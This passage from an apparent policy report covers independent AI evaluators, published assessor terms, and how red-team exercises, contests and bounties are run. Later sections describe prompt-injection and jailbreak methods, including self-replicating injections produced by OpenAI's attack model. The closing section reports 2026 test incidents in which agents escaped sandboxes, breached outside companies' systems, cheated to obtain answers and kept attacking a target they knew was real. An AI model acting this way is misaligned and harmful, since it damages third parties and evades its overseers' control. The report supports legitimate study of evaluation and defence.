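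The result is best treated as expert testimony. Well-informed people with unusual access reached a conclusion and said how unsure they were, but nobody outside can repeat their analysis. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which is some reason to think they did not simply find what they were looking for. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment shared the main judgement.

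METR compared recent progress with a period of nineteen months, and its claim concerned well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and a clear measure of success. AP (2026) summarised the finding more broadly, as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. Progress on vaguer work, such as deciding which research question to pursue, could be slower or faster.

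Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers therefore have less evidence for judging a forecast than for judging the estimate of past progress. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all. He also supports a proposal for the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators see evidence that the company will not publish.

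The assessment still gave the public information that Anthropic's own reporting had not. In August Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. METR could read the private version of the same report, which, according to Brinsa, put the central estimate of the speedup just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall speedup above 2 seemed plausible. METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording may have been accurate, but it made the company seem further from a threshold than the private figures indicated.

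### OpenAI's principles for its assessors

OpenAI published its terms for outside assessors on 22 September 2026, in a document by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with external safety experts. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the document contains four areas for assessment and seven principles for conducting it. OpenAI wants assessors to have enough access to challenge its assumptions and reach their own conclusions about its safeguards.

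The document defines a safety claim as a specific assertion about a model that bears on its safety and that evidence can test. The claim should state the risks and conditions it covers, its assumptions and its limits. "This model refuses to help with cyberattacks" would be a poor safety claim because it gives an assessor no conditions to test. A better one would specify the kinds of attack, the safeguards switched on and the effort an attacker might make. A safety case combines safety claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of some activity, and it must state what risk remains.

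OpenAI wants several outside assessors to review the safety cases, each taking the parts that fit their expertise. They would check whether the evidence is sound, whether staff followed the conditions in the safety case, and whether training rewarded deception or evading restrictions. OpenAI also wants assessors with grey-box access to test whether its safeguards withstand jailbreaks and stop models from giving dangerous help in biology and cybersecurity. Other tests would examine how AI agents behave around access controls and sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) under realistic conditions.

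Developers would get time to fix what the assessors find before publication, and could request redactions. Delaying publication of a working jailbreak protects the public by keeping it from attackers while the developer fixes it. The argument for delay is weaker when attackers couldn't use the finding. If an assessor discovers that staff ignored a condition in a safety case, for example, the delay mainly gives the company time to prepare its response. A fixed deadline would limit this, as would separate treatment for findings that nobody can exploit.

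If the assessor can refuse, a right to request redactions is weaker than Anthropic's right to require them. By contrast, OpenAI's 2025 terms required the company's approval before publication. Before signing, an assessor should ask who has the final say if the two sides disagree.

### The AEF-1 standard

Evaluators have written their own rules. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks before release, helped develop the AEF-1 standard with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum. SecureBio explains how it applies the standard to access, conflicts of interest, control of the analysis, openness about methods, and sensitive information.

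The evaluator asks for a version of the model as close as possible to the one the developer will release, and for another without safety filters or safety training. Its reports list the versions it received and disclose when access was too limited to judge a risk. Readers commonly assume that evaluators who found nothing had enough access to look, and these disclosures guard against that mistake.

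SecureBio asks some for-profit developers to cover the cost of an assessment, charges nothing for others, and states in every public report whether the developer paid. It never accepts funding that depends on the results. METR is stricter and refuses all payment, but this requires donors. An evaluator without them may have to choose between charging for a test and not running it. If it charges, disclosing the payment at least lets readers take it into account.

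SecureBio chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and writing of its public reports. Developers see a report before publication and can flag confidential business information for removal, but they may not hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. SecureBio also withholds material that could help someone make a biological weapon, and it states whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions. Where publication is appropriate, it releases its own report or statement alongside the developer's so that the developer cannot present SecureBio's findings out of context.

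The rule against hiding performance works well when the finding can be separated from the trade secret. A developer can remove a filter's design from a report and still disclose that the filter failed. That separation was harder in METR's November assessment of the speed of Anthropic's research. To check METR's answer, a reader would need data such as how much computing power goes into each kind of training, which is also what a competitor would most like to know. A ban on hiding unfavourable results would not have settled which of those figures METR could publish.

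Evaluators wrote the AEF-1 standard for themselves, and SecureBio's account describes its own conduct. A developer or journalist can use AEF-1 as a checklist, but a claim to follow it is only as reliable as the evaluator's disclosures.

### Can METR be a check on Anthropic?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. The essay appeared in September, after Amodei's commitment but a month before Anthropic announced the terms. Its four main objections concern METR's lack of authority, its size, its money and its social ties.

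A bank cannot opt out of supervision by government examiners, but METR can stay at Anthropic only as long as Anthropic allows it, and Gyges expects METR's staff to know this. The October terms limit what Anthropic can do to a report, but they do not make METR a regulator. In an older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Publicity gives METR some protection, because Anthropic could hardly end such a prominent arrangement without people asking why. In METR's pilot earlier in the year, a company could have dropped out without the public knowing.

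Gyges also notes that METR has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands. The November assessment took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about half a person-year, which is enough to study one question in depth but not to watch a whole company. METR is growing, and it announced in its *Updates* in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, partly for risk assessments and incident investigations. Even so, six people at Anthropic have to choose what to look at, so readers should not take their silence on a subject as approval.

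The facts about funding are mostly public, and the dispute is over what they mean. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses significant free tokens from the companies, which Gyges values in the millions of dollars and regards as a form of payment. Gyges's essay also traces some of METR's funding back to people with a stake in Anthropic. The main funders of Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation, are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Coefficient Giving funded the research centre from which METR was spun out. It also funded a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and that programme later gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that everyone expected this money to reach METR but admits having no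 proof.

The tokens are the more direct concern, because Anthropic itself supplies them and can stop. The grants are less directly tied to Anthropic, and METR has many other donors, including foundations and the British government's AISI. METR could easily improve this by publishing the value of the tokens it receives from each company and how much of that value it uses for work other than evaluating that company.

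METR has disclosed that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, and suggests that it hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest in public. METR has a written conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose any conflict it cannot remove, but disclosing a friendship does not make an evaluator more willing to write something damaging about a friend's company. Replacing METR with an evaluator that lacks these ties would have drawbacks too. Accenture may have fewer friends at Anthropic, but Anthropic pays it, and Stanciuc notes that no standards for such work exist yet.

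METR's published work is some evidence that these ties have not silenced it. In May 2026 METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, and in November it opened its assessment by drawing attention to the redactions. But METR has also agreed with Anthropic each time on the most important point. It accepted the February report's conclusion on other evidence, and it agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, though it thought it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR has not yet had to tell Anthropic publicly, before a valuable release, that a model is too dangerous, which would be a much harder test of its independence.

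### What happened when pollution auditors stopped working for their clients

Nobody has run an experiment on who should choose and pay AI evaluators, but economists have run one with factory auditors. The Indian state of Gujarat required certain polluting plants to choose and pay private auditors, who measured the plants' emissions and reported to the state's regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly moved 233 of 473 plants to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

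Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

The engineers made the same kind of visits to plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports there with actual emissions. Those auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, when 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, which suggests that incentives mattered more than individual honesty. Plants under the new system responded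 by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants cut it most.

The percentages from Gujarat do not carry over to AI. Auditors there competed for fees in a market where false passes were normal, whereas METR takes no fees and has a reputation to lose. The experiment also introduced random assignment, central payment and repeated measurements together, so it cannot show how much each contributed to the improvement. Finally, the plants had a regulator to fear, while better reports about an AI developer might change little if nobody can act on them.

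A client who chooses and pays the auditor can badly distort the results, even when the auditor has official approval and a duty to report accurately. This finding does carry over to AI, and it applies most directly to paid evaluators such as Accenture. The pooled funding that Anthropic says it would prefer resembles Gujarat's central fund, but it would solve only part of the problem if each developer could still choose its own evaluator. Random assignment would be difficult for now, because few organisations can do this work and they specialise in different risks, but a body outside the companies could still choose the evaluator for each developer.

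Repeated measurements may be the easiest part to copy. An eleven-week assessment is more expensive to redo than a chimney measurement, which an engineer can repeat in a day, but a second team would only need to check a sample. With the same confidential access, it could rerun a few of METR's redacted analyses and publish whether the results matched, without releasing the data that Anthropic wants to keep from its competitors.

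## How to run a red-team exercise, a contest or a bounty

Evaluators with access to a model and freedom to publish must still decide what to attack and what counts as a failure. In a red-team exercise, the organiser picks the testers and gives them a model for a set time. A contest is open to anyone and pays those who do best. A bounty pays only people who find a specified kind of flaw.

Red-team exercises, contests and bounties need much the same planning. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI runs exercises with outsiders, from choosing testers to turning their findings into automated tests. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) explains how Scale AI, which sells red-teaming to AI developers and other clients, tested in September 2026 whether six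 models would help with cyberattacks.

### Stating the question and defining a violation

Ahmad and colleagues pair each area of testing with questions about what could go wrong, whom it would hurt, and who or what would cause it. A specific question, such as "Would the model write working attack code for someone who could not write it alone?", helps the organiser decide which testers to look for and what they should try. "Is the model safe?" is too vague to test. To choose between questions, an organiser can use early test results, past problems and the product's expected uses.

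Scale asked whether a model could tell attackers from defenders, who need the same tools. A port scanner, for example, finds open entry points on a computer network, which a security team wants to close and a criminal wants to exploit. Most people who ask an AI model for such help are developers, students and defenders, so a model that refuses them all does harm.

Before testing anything, Scale listed what it would cover, including eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. It also wrote scoring rules, because without them two reviewers can read the same conversation and disagree about whether anything went wrong. Writing the rules in advance also makes it harder for an organiser to explain away an awkward result.

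Testers will still find problems that nobody defined in advance. OpenAI's outside testers discovered that GPT-4o, a model that can hold spoken conversations, sometimes imitated the user's voice. OpenAI then built safeguards and tests for this. A good plan sets fixed rules for the violations the organiser expects and assigns someone to review any other problems testers find.

### Choosing testers

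The right testers depend on what the exercise is testing. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the risk that a model might seek power. For DALL-E 3, an image generator, it was more interested in people who understood misinformation and bias in pictures. Ahmad and colleagues also consider testers' education, gender, age, location and languages. They warn that many testers have research or business interests and can benefit from seeing a model early, so an organiser should ask about these interests before inviting anyone.

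A tester's background affects which attacks they think of and which answers strike them as wrong. A lawyer may notice an invented court case that a programmer would accept. OpenAI's GPT-4o testers had a wide range of voices and accents, and the company used their data to build tests of how well the model worked for different speakers. In *STAR* (2024), Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind matched testers to the demographic groups that an attack targeted, and found that this made the testers' judgements of harm more sensitive.

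Profession is a poor guide to skill at attacking models. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the top performer on the company's original contest platform was a Melbourne lawyer who happened to be good at tricking models. An organiser could therefore recruit attackers by their track record and use professional background only when choosing people to judge answers.

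| Who attacks | Good at finding | Likely to miss | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited experts | Dangerous help in their own field, flaws in unreleased models | Problems outside their field | Fees, and weeks of staff time for each exercise |
| Lay testers | Confusing, biased or offensive answers in ordinary use | Errors that only a specialist would notice | Sorting many reports of uneven quality |
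| Automated attackers | Many variations of an attack, on every new version | Harms that their designers did not tell them to look for | A lot of computing power to train, much less for each extra attack |
| Open contests | New methods, differences between models | Anything outside the set scenarios | Prizes, plus realistic test environments |
| Bounties | Rare and serious failures, such as universal jailbreaks | Weaknesses that fall short of the reward | A large payment for each success, plus staff to check claims |

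An organiser can combine these methods. Experts might explore a new model for a few weeks, an automated attacker might then generate many variations of the attacks they found, and a bounty could stay open after release.

### Choosing the model version and writing instructions

Ahmad and colleagues recommend choosing which version of a model to test according to the goal of the exercise. An early version without safeguards shows what the model can do, but it is awkward to use and its flaws may disappear before release. Testers can find what the developer still has to fix by using a nearly finished version with safeguards. Only the released product includes everything that protects the public, such as monitoring and account bans, but by then the public is already using it.

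Testers need to know what the model can do, which safeguards it has, which risks matter most and how to record what they find. If the aim is to discover new risks, OpenAI often gives testers open-ended instructions and lets them follow their curiosity. For a more structured test, it can specify the subject, the kind of attacker to imitate and the format of the results. Organizers should also tell testers what they may do without risking a ban or a lawsuit, and where they can get support if the material upsets them.

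The interface affects what testers find. Direct access through code lets them run many attacks automatically, while the consumer product keeps their testing closer to ordinary use. OpenAI has built a testing screen that shows several answers to a prompt side by side, so testers can more easily notice when only some are dangerous.

### Recording attempts and judging answers

OpenAI asks testers to record either the prompt and answer or the whole conversation, the type of problem, how severe it is and why they think so. Testers should also record failed attempts, because ten successes in twenty attempts suggest a much more frequent problem than ten in twenty thousand. They should note the date and the exact version of the model, since the developer may change the product soon afterwards.

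Scale has graders score the request before they read the model's answer, because the same request looks more malicious when the answer is dangerous than when it is harmless. Graders then score how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to supply. Working code brings a user closer than an explanation does, because the user only has to find a target and doesn't have to write the code.

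Scale uses both scores to decide how serious a finding is. When a model supplies a certain kind of working scanner, Scale rates the finding medium if the user asked to check their own code and critical if the user named a target. If the user names a victim, even a description of how to attack counts as a failure. Graders ignore cover stories such as "I am a penetration tester". They score the conversation as a whole because attackers often split a job into harmless-looking pieces.

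Scale also counts wrong refusals as failures, such as refusing to help the nurse check a prescription. Otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. To find wrong refusals, Scale writes requests on one topic in four ways and checks that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises.

In the September test, Scale used 1,849 prompts written by people. An AI judge counted an answer as a violation if it was meant for attack and specific enough to act on. The worst of the six, a model anyone can download, produced a violation on 44% of the prompts. Every closed model from a leading developer stayed below 16%, and the best two were below 1%. But each prompt was a single message, so these figures do not cover attackers who split up a job, which Oathout and colleagues warn about.

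Judging what an AI agent did is easier than judging what a model wrote. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that the security company Gray Swan held in late 2025. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. For most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action, and an AI judge then scored whether the agent's final answer hid this from the user. An attack had to pass both checks. Contestants can hardly dispute a record that the agent sent money, but the AI judge's pass mark of 7 out of 10 was a judgement call, which the organisers based on earlier contests and did not tune on this one.

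Organisers can also let contestants appeal against verdicts. In an earlier Gray Swan contest, an AI system gave quick first verdicts and human experts from government institutes reviewed the disputed ones. This costs less than having experts read everything. Contestants want their prizes, so they have a reason to appeal when the AI judge misses a successful attack, but nobody has the same reason to appeal when it wrongly counts an attack as a success.

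### Turning findings into repeatable tests

Red-team results go out of date when the developer changes the model, so Ahmad and colleagues recommend turning testers' prompts into automated tests that the developer can easily run on each new version. When testers of DALL-E 3 found gaps in its protection against misleading, sexual and self-harm images, OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts like theirs. An AI classifier then checked whether the system refused or rewrote the requests that broke the rules.

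Contests can supply many such tests. Dziemian and colleagues built a set of 2,679 attacks by taking up to nine successful ones for each combination of model and scenario. They published the testing software but only 95 of the attacks, all of which had worked on an open model and on none of the closed ones. Developers received the attacks on their own models, and the British and American government institutes received everything. Keeping the other attacks private stops criminals from copying them and makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass the test.

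The choice of attacks affects how hard the test is. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way round. A test built mainly from attacks that beat weak models would therefore make a strong model look more robust than it is.

Even a good set of attacks becomes outdated. Dziemian and colleagues point out that attackers who adapt to a defence can easily get past systems for which older attacks had a reported success rate of zero. An organiser who reuses a set should keep adding to it, and should not treat a rising score as proof that the model is safer against new attacks.

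### Automated attackers and GPT-Red

Developers need thousands of varied attacks for training, and people are slow to produce them. OpenAI therefore built GPT-Red, an AI model that only attacks other models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) explains that the company trained the model by self-play, in which an attacker and several defenders improve by competing. GPT-Red earned rewards for making a defender fail, and the defenders earned rewards for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. As the defenders got better, GPT-Red had to find stronger attacks. OpenAI used about as much computing power to train it as for some of its largest training runs of this kind, and keeps it for internal use.

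OpenAI tried GPT-Red on a copy of Gray Swan's late-2025 contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, while human contestants had succeeded in 13%. The scenarios differed from those in its training. But the comparison is not quite fair to the humans, who spread their effort over 13 models whose names they could not see. OpenAI also does not report how many attempts either side made. Some of the gap may therefore reflect differences in effort, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

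GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulated copy and then used its best attacks on the live agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50 as well, and to cancel another customer's order. OpenAI reported the weaknesses and was testing new safeguards when it published the results.

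GPT-Red's main purpose is to make OpenAI's own models harder to attack. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which then failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which an attacker sends straight to the model. On OpenAI's hardest test of such attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol failed a sixth as often as the company's best model of four months earlier. OpenAI also checked whether the model had become less capable or started refusing legitimate requests, and found neither effect.

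The 0.05% figure comes from tests with the same attacker that helped train the model, so it is weak evidence of how the model would do against a different one. OpenAI's later results also vary by type of attack. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks in OpenAI's October tests but 97.13% of indirect ones. Nearly three in a hundred indirect attacks therefore succeeded, and an attacker can try as often as they like.

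GPT-Red's ideas may be less original than its success rate suggests. OpenAI credits an early version with finding a new class of attack that uses fake reasoning. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. But *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) lists text that imitates a model's own reasoning among the common methods used in a contest held more than a year before OpenAI's announcement. GPT-Red's contribution may have been to develop a known idea and produce enough examples to train against it.

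In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red had produced prompt injections that copy themselves from one agent to the next, like a computer worm. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents in the simulations copied the hidden instructions into their own emails and files. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulations and plans to train future models against this behaviour. A human contestant who attacks one agent at a time would probably not have discovered it.

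### Public contests

The first large public exercise took place at the hacker conference DEF CON in Las Vegas in August 2023. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people attacked eight language models and produced more than 17,000 conversations on 21 topics, according to Humane Intelligence, one of the organisers. The exercise showed that people with no special training could take part in large numbers. *To Err is AI* (McGregor et al., 2024) describes a different format used at DEF CON a year later, in which 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. A panel paid those who could show that the model's documentation needed to change, so contestants had to produce a failure and argue that it mattered.

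Gray Swan started its contest platform, the Arena, in September 2024. At first, skilled contestants could usually jailbreak even the best-protected models within about a day. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, Gray Swan, Britain's AISI and several leading developers ran a contest that tested AI agents in 44 realistic scenarios. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models for $171,800 in prizes. They succeeded more than 62,000 times and made every model break its rules. Indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct ones 5.7%, so a test that covered only what users type would have missed the more successful kind of attack.

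In the late-2025 contest, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 attempts succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are not comparable with those from the spring contest, because the scenarios and models were different and an attack now also had to stay hidden from the user.

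Prizes came to only about $3 for each success in the spring contest and $5 in the later one, but that leaves out the cost of the platform, the staff and running the models. There were also far fewer separate flaws than successes, because many successes used the same trick. In the later contest, some methods worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

The success rates are also hard to interpret because contestants chose which models to attack, and a few skilled people had a large influence on the results. Gray Swan reduced the bias by hiding the models' names and listing the models in a different order for each person. Contestants knew more than most real attackers would, including the earlier conversation and the exact action they had to trigger. But they had only one message to trigger it, whereas a real attacker might adapt to the agent's replies. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their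 results as an upper limit for single-message attacks of this kind, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

Gray Swan has repeated the contest through 2026, with new scenarios and newer models each time. The largest round opened on 20 October with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, and Gray Swan released new scenarios weekly until 2 November. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from Reflection AI, reports that contestants attacked agents in the harnesses that companies use in their products. This makes the results more relevant to customers than results from a simplified copy would be. In a separate round in late November with 24 models, the rate of successful attempts ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

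Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking agents takes much more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did, so fewer people are both able and willing to do it. The company now offers beginners' challenges and training certificates. If the pool shrinks anyway, attacks could succeed less often because the attackers are less skilled, even if the models have not improved. An organiser who wants to compare rounds could invite some of the same skilled people each time.

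OpenAI ran a different kind of contest when it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* (Weedon, 2025) describes a $500,000 challenge on Kaggle, a data science competition website. OpenAI asked for previously unreported flaws, such as deception, deliberate underperformance in tests or cheating to earn a reward. Gray Swan's contestants knew exactly which action they had to cause, whereas OpenAI's had to find a problem and convince judges that it was new and important. An open-ended contest like this can reveal problems that the organiser did not think of, but it cannot produce a success rate. The contest also came after the release, when OpenAI could no longer recall the models.

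### Bounties on safeguards

Developers' best-known bounties on safeguards pay for universal jailbreaks, because a method that unlocks many dangerous answers is much more useful to an attacker than a trick that works once. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes such a bounty, run on a prototype of the classifiers. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions. To win, they needed detailed answers to all ten. The rewards went up to $15,000, but nobody found a universal jailbreak.

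In February 2025 Anthropic opened an eight-level demonstration version to the public. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat messages. Four teams passed all eight levels and shared $55,000. One team used a universal jailbreak, another used one that was borderline universal, and the other two used several separate jailbreaks.

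About a week of public attention seems to have achieved what two months of invited testing had not, though the two rounds tested different systems. The prototype had refused too many harmless questions, and Anthropic changed it before the public challenge, so the earlier result partly reflected a less useful model. The average invited tester also spent only about 16 hours on the task, much less than a determined criminal might.

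Anthropic later offered selected researchers up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of classifiers it had not yet released. It now runs an ongoing programme on its deployed systems. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* lists another purpose for the bounty, to test whether the company's monitoring detects the attacks. This takes little extra work, because the company can compare the reports it receives with the alarms that went off.

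OpenAI has run similar bounties for biology. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got past all ten safety questions, and $10,000 for the first team to do so with several prompts. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the number of questions to five and dropped the fixed second prize, though OpenAI could still make smaller awards. In July OpenAI (2026) replaced these rounds with an ongoing private programme and raised the reward to $50,000, with GPT-5.6 as the only target after 27 July. Participants apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

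The higher reward may mean that universal jailbreaks have become harder to find, or that OpenAI wants to attract better testers. OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether anyone had won. An unclaimed reward is evidence of a strong safeguard only if capable people tried hard to claim it. A developer could publish the number of participants, the hours they spent and the number of winners without revealing any jailbreak.

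The rules also affect what people report. If a company pays only for complete success, someone who gets past four questions out of five may keep working in private, or give up and say nothing. Smaller fixed payments for partial success would bring in more of these near misses, but also more weak reports for staff to check. OpenAI covers other problems through a broader safety bounty launched in March 2026. According to GReverse's *OpenAI Puts $25K Bounty on Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), it pays up to $25,000 for serious flaws in AI agents.

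### Is red-teaming security theatre?

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues reviewed cases from industry and the research literature in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024). They found that exercises differed in what they tested, who did the testing and with what resources, and what decisions followed. The purpose was often vague. They accepted that companies might use red-teaming well in private, but argued that presenting it as a cure for every risk came close to security theatre, which means measures that make people feel safe without making them safer.

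The complaint about vague purposes is weaker now. Gray Swan states the forbidden action and the conditions for success in each contest scenario, and Anthropic and OpenAI define what their bounties will pay for. Many exercises also lead to changes, so they are more than a ritual. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, and it took no more than one business day to fix the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent.

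Much of this work still leaves unclear how the findings affect decisions. Weedon praised OpenAI for inviting outsiders to test gpt-oss, but could not tell which flaws the company already knew about, how it would choose what to fix or whether the findings would change anything. Without that information, Weedon wrote, it is hard to distinguish real safety work from "accountability theater". OpenAI's private biology bounty has the same weakness. Keeping a working jailbreak secret is sensible, but that is no reason to withhold how many people tried and how many succeeded.

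A rigorous exercise can also test for the wrong things. Developers mostly pay people to find attacks that determined outsiders could use, such as universal jailbreaks and prompt injections. Weedon notes that OpenAI's challenge put little emphasis on existing harms, and mentions models' uneven performance across languages as a neglected problem. These contests would not have found the misleading liver results in Google's AI Overviews, which appeared without anyone attacking the system. A company that cites its red-teaming as evidence of general safety is therefore open to Feffer and colleagues' criticism, even if the exercise was excellent.

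An exercise also does not determine how many failures are too many. An attack success rate of 0.5% might be acceptable for an agent that sorts holiday photographs but alarming for one that can make bank transfers. A developer that sets the threshold after seeing the results can choose one that its model passes. Ahmad and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, concluded that red-teaming needs thresholds set by outsiders and ways to hold developers accountable for the risks testers find.

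## How testing can cause harm and how to prevent it

Testing a chatbot usually produces only text, but testing an AI agent can do damage directly, because the agent runs code, connects to networks and logs in to accounts. Evaluators therefore normally run agents in a sandbox to limit their access to other systems, as AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains.

Tests of hacking ability are especially risky. To measure a model's full ability, evaluators switch off the released product's cyberattack filters and tell the model to attack something. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that these tests favour models that persist and find ways round obstacles, and that evaluators run them many thousands of times. With that many runs, even behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 will probably turn up.

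In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, AISI and Meta all disclosed tests in which models had acted against real people or organisations without being told to.

### OpenAI's test and the breach of Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing several of its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. The sandbox had no direct internet access, but it was connected to a shared internal service for installing software, and that service had flaws nobody knew about. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got onto the internet, exchanged messages that OpenAI had not authorised and searched other companies' systems for the answers.

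They ran code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also broke into a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal and took control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI (2026) found that they had also used four accounts on other public services. The breach did not affect OpenAI's customer data.

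The agents gained nothing from it. Most already had the right answer through cheating, but they wrongly believed that OpenAI's grader would also check how they had found it. The difficulty of the tasks seems to have contributed. There were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages.

OpenAI also missed early warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and the internet without permission. When heavy agent activity crashed the internal service in early July, the people leading the response did not realise what the agents were doing, so they rebuilt the service and restarted the tests. OpenAI had software for monitoring models' reasoning but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents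 breached Hugging Face.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, and the company connected it to the intrusion the next day. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a contractor from Redwood Research, describes a hack that the agents coordinated over several days.

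### The faulty tests at Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. On 30 July Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. All three happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find a hidden piece of information on a simulated network. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities for developers, had built the environments. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular about the set-up.

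In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. It continued the attack after recognising that the company was real.

In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model then used the company's credentials to get further into its systems.

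In the remaining case, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real, but it may have stopped by luck, since it usually continued the attack when Anthropic later reran parts of the test. By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the attack.

On 4 August OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models had also exploited a real website during an Irregular test. Meta disclosed a similar case involving its model Muse Spark 1.1 the next day, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026). Irregular says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that these later disclosures concern the same problem a customer first reported on 30 July. An invented company name had matched a little-known real domain. Counting each developer's announcement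 as a separate fault would therefore overstate the total. Irregular says that such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, which made them hard to spot.

### AISI's test with open internet access

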